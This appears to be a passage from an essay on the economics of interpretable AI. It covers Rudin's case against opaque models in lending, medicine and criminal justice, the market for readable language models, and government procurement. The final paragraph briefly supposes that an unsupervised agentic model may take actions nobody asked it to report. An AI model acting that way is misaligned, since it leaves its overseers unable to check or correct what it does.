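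Lenders who attach explanations to opaque models may lose little by their own standards. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* turns explanations into prediction models and measures how much less accurate they are than the original. The difference was small on its datasets, which the paper treats as evidence that a lender can keep an opaque model's accuracy and still learn most of what an interpretable model would have shown.

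Rudin argues that an explanation can make the same predictions as the model it explains, but for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could have used race even if COMPAS did not. This difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race, though a lender that only needs plausible reasons to give its customers can ignore it.

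In medicine, the choice seems to depend on the kind of data. Rudin reports that doctors use hundreds of scoring systems, which add up a few points for facts such as age and symptoms. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review she co-wrote, says additive models have been particularly successful with large sets of medical records. But in 2018 she saw a trend towards "blind acceptance" of opaque models in medicine, and named radiology as a field with much to gain from automation. She describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and identified the type of machine. An interpretable model would have made this mistake easy to notice, but the demand for automation came from the volume of images, which scoring systems cannot read.

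Criminal justice is the most discouraging case for anyone who expects buyers to choose readable models once they are good enough. The rule list was as accurate as COMPAS, free and short enough to print on a card, but Rudin wrote that this evidence had not changed the justice system's momentum towards proprietary models. She blames the business model, in which a company can charge for each prediction from a secret formula, while nobody would keep paying for three rules that anyone can copy. The company also doesn't suffer when a mistake keeps somebody in prison. The FICO challenge team suggested that FICO might not want to release any readable model it had, because it could benefit from a "secret sauce".

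The interpretability tax was therefore close to zero in this case, and buyers still chose the opaque product. A vendor may also have offered courts training, software and support that a free rule list lacks. Either way, a low tax is not enough to get a readable model adopted if no company can profit from selling it.

That obstacle is smaller for language models. Nobody can copy a model with billions of weights by reading a few explanations, so a developer could show customers which concepts the model used and keep the weights secret. But detailed explanations could help rivals train imitations, which is one reason OpenAI hid its models' reasoning.

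### The market for readable language models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argued that companies avoid using AI in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. He called opacity "literally a legal blocker" in some cases, such as mortgage assessments. He said Anthropic would therefore try to use interpretability to gain a "unique advantage", especially in industries that highly value explanations, and told competitors who disliked this to invest in interpretability too. Jonathan Dahlberg, who leads applied AI at Anthropic, told the consultancy Deloitte that interpretability research would become essential in regulated industries.

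The legal part of the argument is too strong, at least for American lenders. They can use an opaque model if they give specific and accurate reasons for each loan they refuse. The commercial part may be right, but Amodei was thinking of a "brain scan" for existing models. A customer who pays Anthropic for better explanations gives it a reason to improve post-hoc methods, but not to change Claude's architecture.

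Many buyers may not need an interpretable model. In a conversation published by Lawfare, the interpretability researcher Josh Batson distinguishes interpretability, which accounts for how a model does something almost step by step, from explainability, which means giving an explanation that makes sense to the person receiving it. A borrower who has been refused a loan needs explainability. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told VentureBeat that interpretability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, and that people judge most technologies by whether they work reliably. A hospital that takes this view would ask for trial results and not pay extra to see inside the model.

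Guide Labs is the clearest test of demand for language models that are interpretable by design. In its launch announcement, the company imagined a doctor checking the reasons for a diagnosis, a loan officer checking whether a model relied on race or gender, and a biologist controlling the properties of a new protein. It raised $9.3 million from investors led by Initialized Capital. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presented the company's first platform on June 3, 2026. Clarity is a chatbot that runs on Steerling-8B. Users can see which concepts contributed to each block of text, find similar passages in the training data, and strengthen or suppress a concept. Clarity was an invitation-only research preview, and Guide Labs was still looking for companies to develop products with.

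One demonstration in the announcement shows how far this is from what a high-stakes buyer needs. Clarity described a computer scientist in male terms. The user suppressed a concept called "Person-Role Nouns", and the next description was gender-neutral. Plant and Guo suggest that this should increase confidence in using the chatbot for hiring. But a person who read only the concept names would not have known that this one affected gender, which looks like leakage. A neutral description is also little evidence of how the model would rank male and female applicants, which an employer would have to test separately.

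Investors have put more money into interpreting ordinary models than into building interpretable ones. Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 in a round that included Anthropic. That was more than five times what Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models, had raised. Goodfire's main product at the time, Ember, finds concepts in models that other companies have trained. Investors later valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion.

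Both companies are tiny compared with the frontier developers. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed that figure by the end of July. At that rate, Anthropic takes in $9.3 million every 75 minutes and an amount equal to Goodfire's valuation every week. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. Frontier developers have grown this large while selling opaque models, so opacity has not kept most customers away. The buyers it does keep away are hard to count because they don't appear in revenue figures.

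### Governments as buyers

A government could deliberately create demand for interpretable AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that federal agencies prefer interpretable AI when they buy advanced systems for high-stakes and national security work. An agency would then add the expected cost of hidden faults to a system's price. Suppose an opaque system costs $10 million and a more interpretable one costs $12 million. If the agency expects hidden faults in the opaque system to cost it an additional $3 million, it would buy the interpretable one, because the opaque one would cost $13 million in total.

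The decision depends entirely on the $3 million, which nobody has an accepted way of estimating. The memo acknowledges that agencies would need to rank systems by interpretability and that this is currently hard. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology could develop measures, though this might be premature. The memo's definition of interpretable AI also includes ordinary models that their developers have studied with good post-hoc tools, and those would probably be the cheapest way to qualify.

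The memo also proposes tax credits for companies that adopt interpretable AI, as well as advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a set standard. Such a commitment would suit an interpretable frontier model, since a developer has to pay for training before it knows whether anyone will buy the result.

Buyers would have to promise large purchases to make an interpretable model worth building. In the earlier invented example, an interpretable frontier model left its developer $5.5 billion worse off, even after counting $1 billion in added revenue. If high-stakes buyers paid 20 percent more for an interpretable model, they would need to buy $27.5 billion worth at ordinary prices to cover that loss. If a cheaper design removed the $5 billion lost by falling behind rivals, $2.5 billion in purchases would be enough. Such purchases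 alone are therefore unlikely to pay for a design as costly as sparse weights, but they could make a difference for a design already close to competitive.

### From a niche to the frontier

Buyers in a small market could still influence frontier developers by funding evidence, such as the matched comparison that Guide Labs did not run for Steerling-8B. A hospital group or an agency that wanted an interpretable model could pay to train it both with and without a concept module, at moderate scale. If the penalty from adding the module were a few percent, frontier developers would have a much better reason to try the design.

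Rudin proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This ban might have removed COMPAS from the courts, but it would not affect frontier models, because no interpretable model equals them. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Language model developers would then have to publish how much less accurate interpretable models are than their own models, or at least than smaller versions of them.

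A niche market for interpretable models would also train people to build them. Rudin complained that universities teach researchers deep learning but not interpretable modelling, and that many organisations have no analysts who can build an interpretable model. Engineers who had spent years building these models for banks could take their skills to a frontier developer. Banks and agencies that bought the models would also have to specify in their contracts what they expected from them, and those contracts could become the basis for the measures that regulators lack.

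However, buyers who want readable decisions could still accept an unreadable frontier model, because they can split the work. Baesens and colleagues describe research suggesting that deep learning is most useful in credit for extracting information from sources such as text, while other methods make the prediction. A lender could have a frontier model read an applicant's bank statements and report that her rent is $1,400 a month. An employee could check that figure against the statements, and the lender could then enter it into an ordinary scorecard to decide on the loan. The decision would be readable even though the language model was not, so the lender would have no reason to pay for a different architecture.

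This works when the opaque model produces something a person can check. It works less well when a hospital or an agency lets the model act for hours without supervision, because nobody can check every step and the model may take actions that no one asked it to report. These buyers have the most to gain from an interpretable model, but they are also the least likely to accept a loss of capability, because they want the most capable model available.
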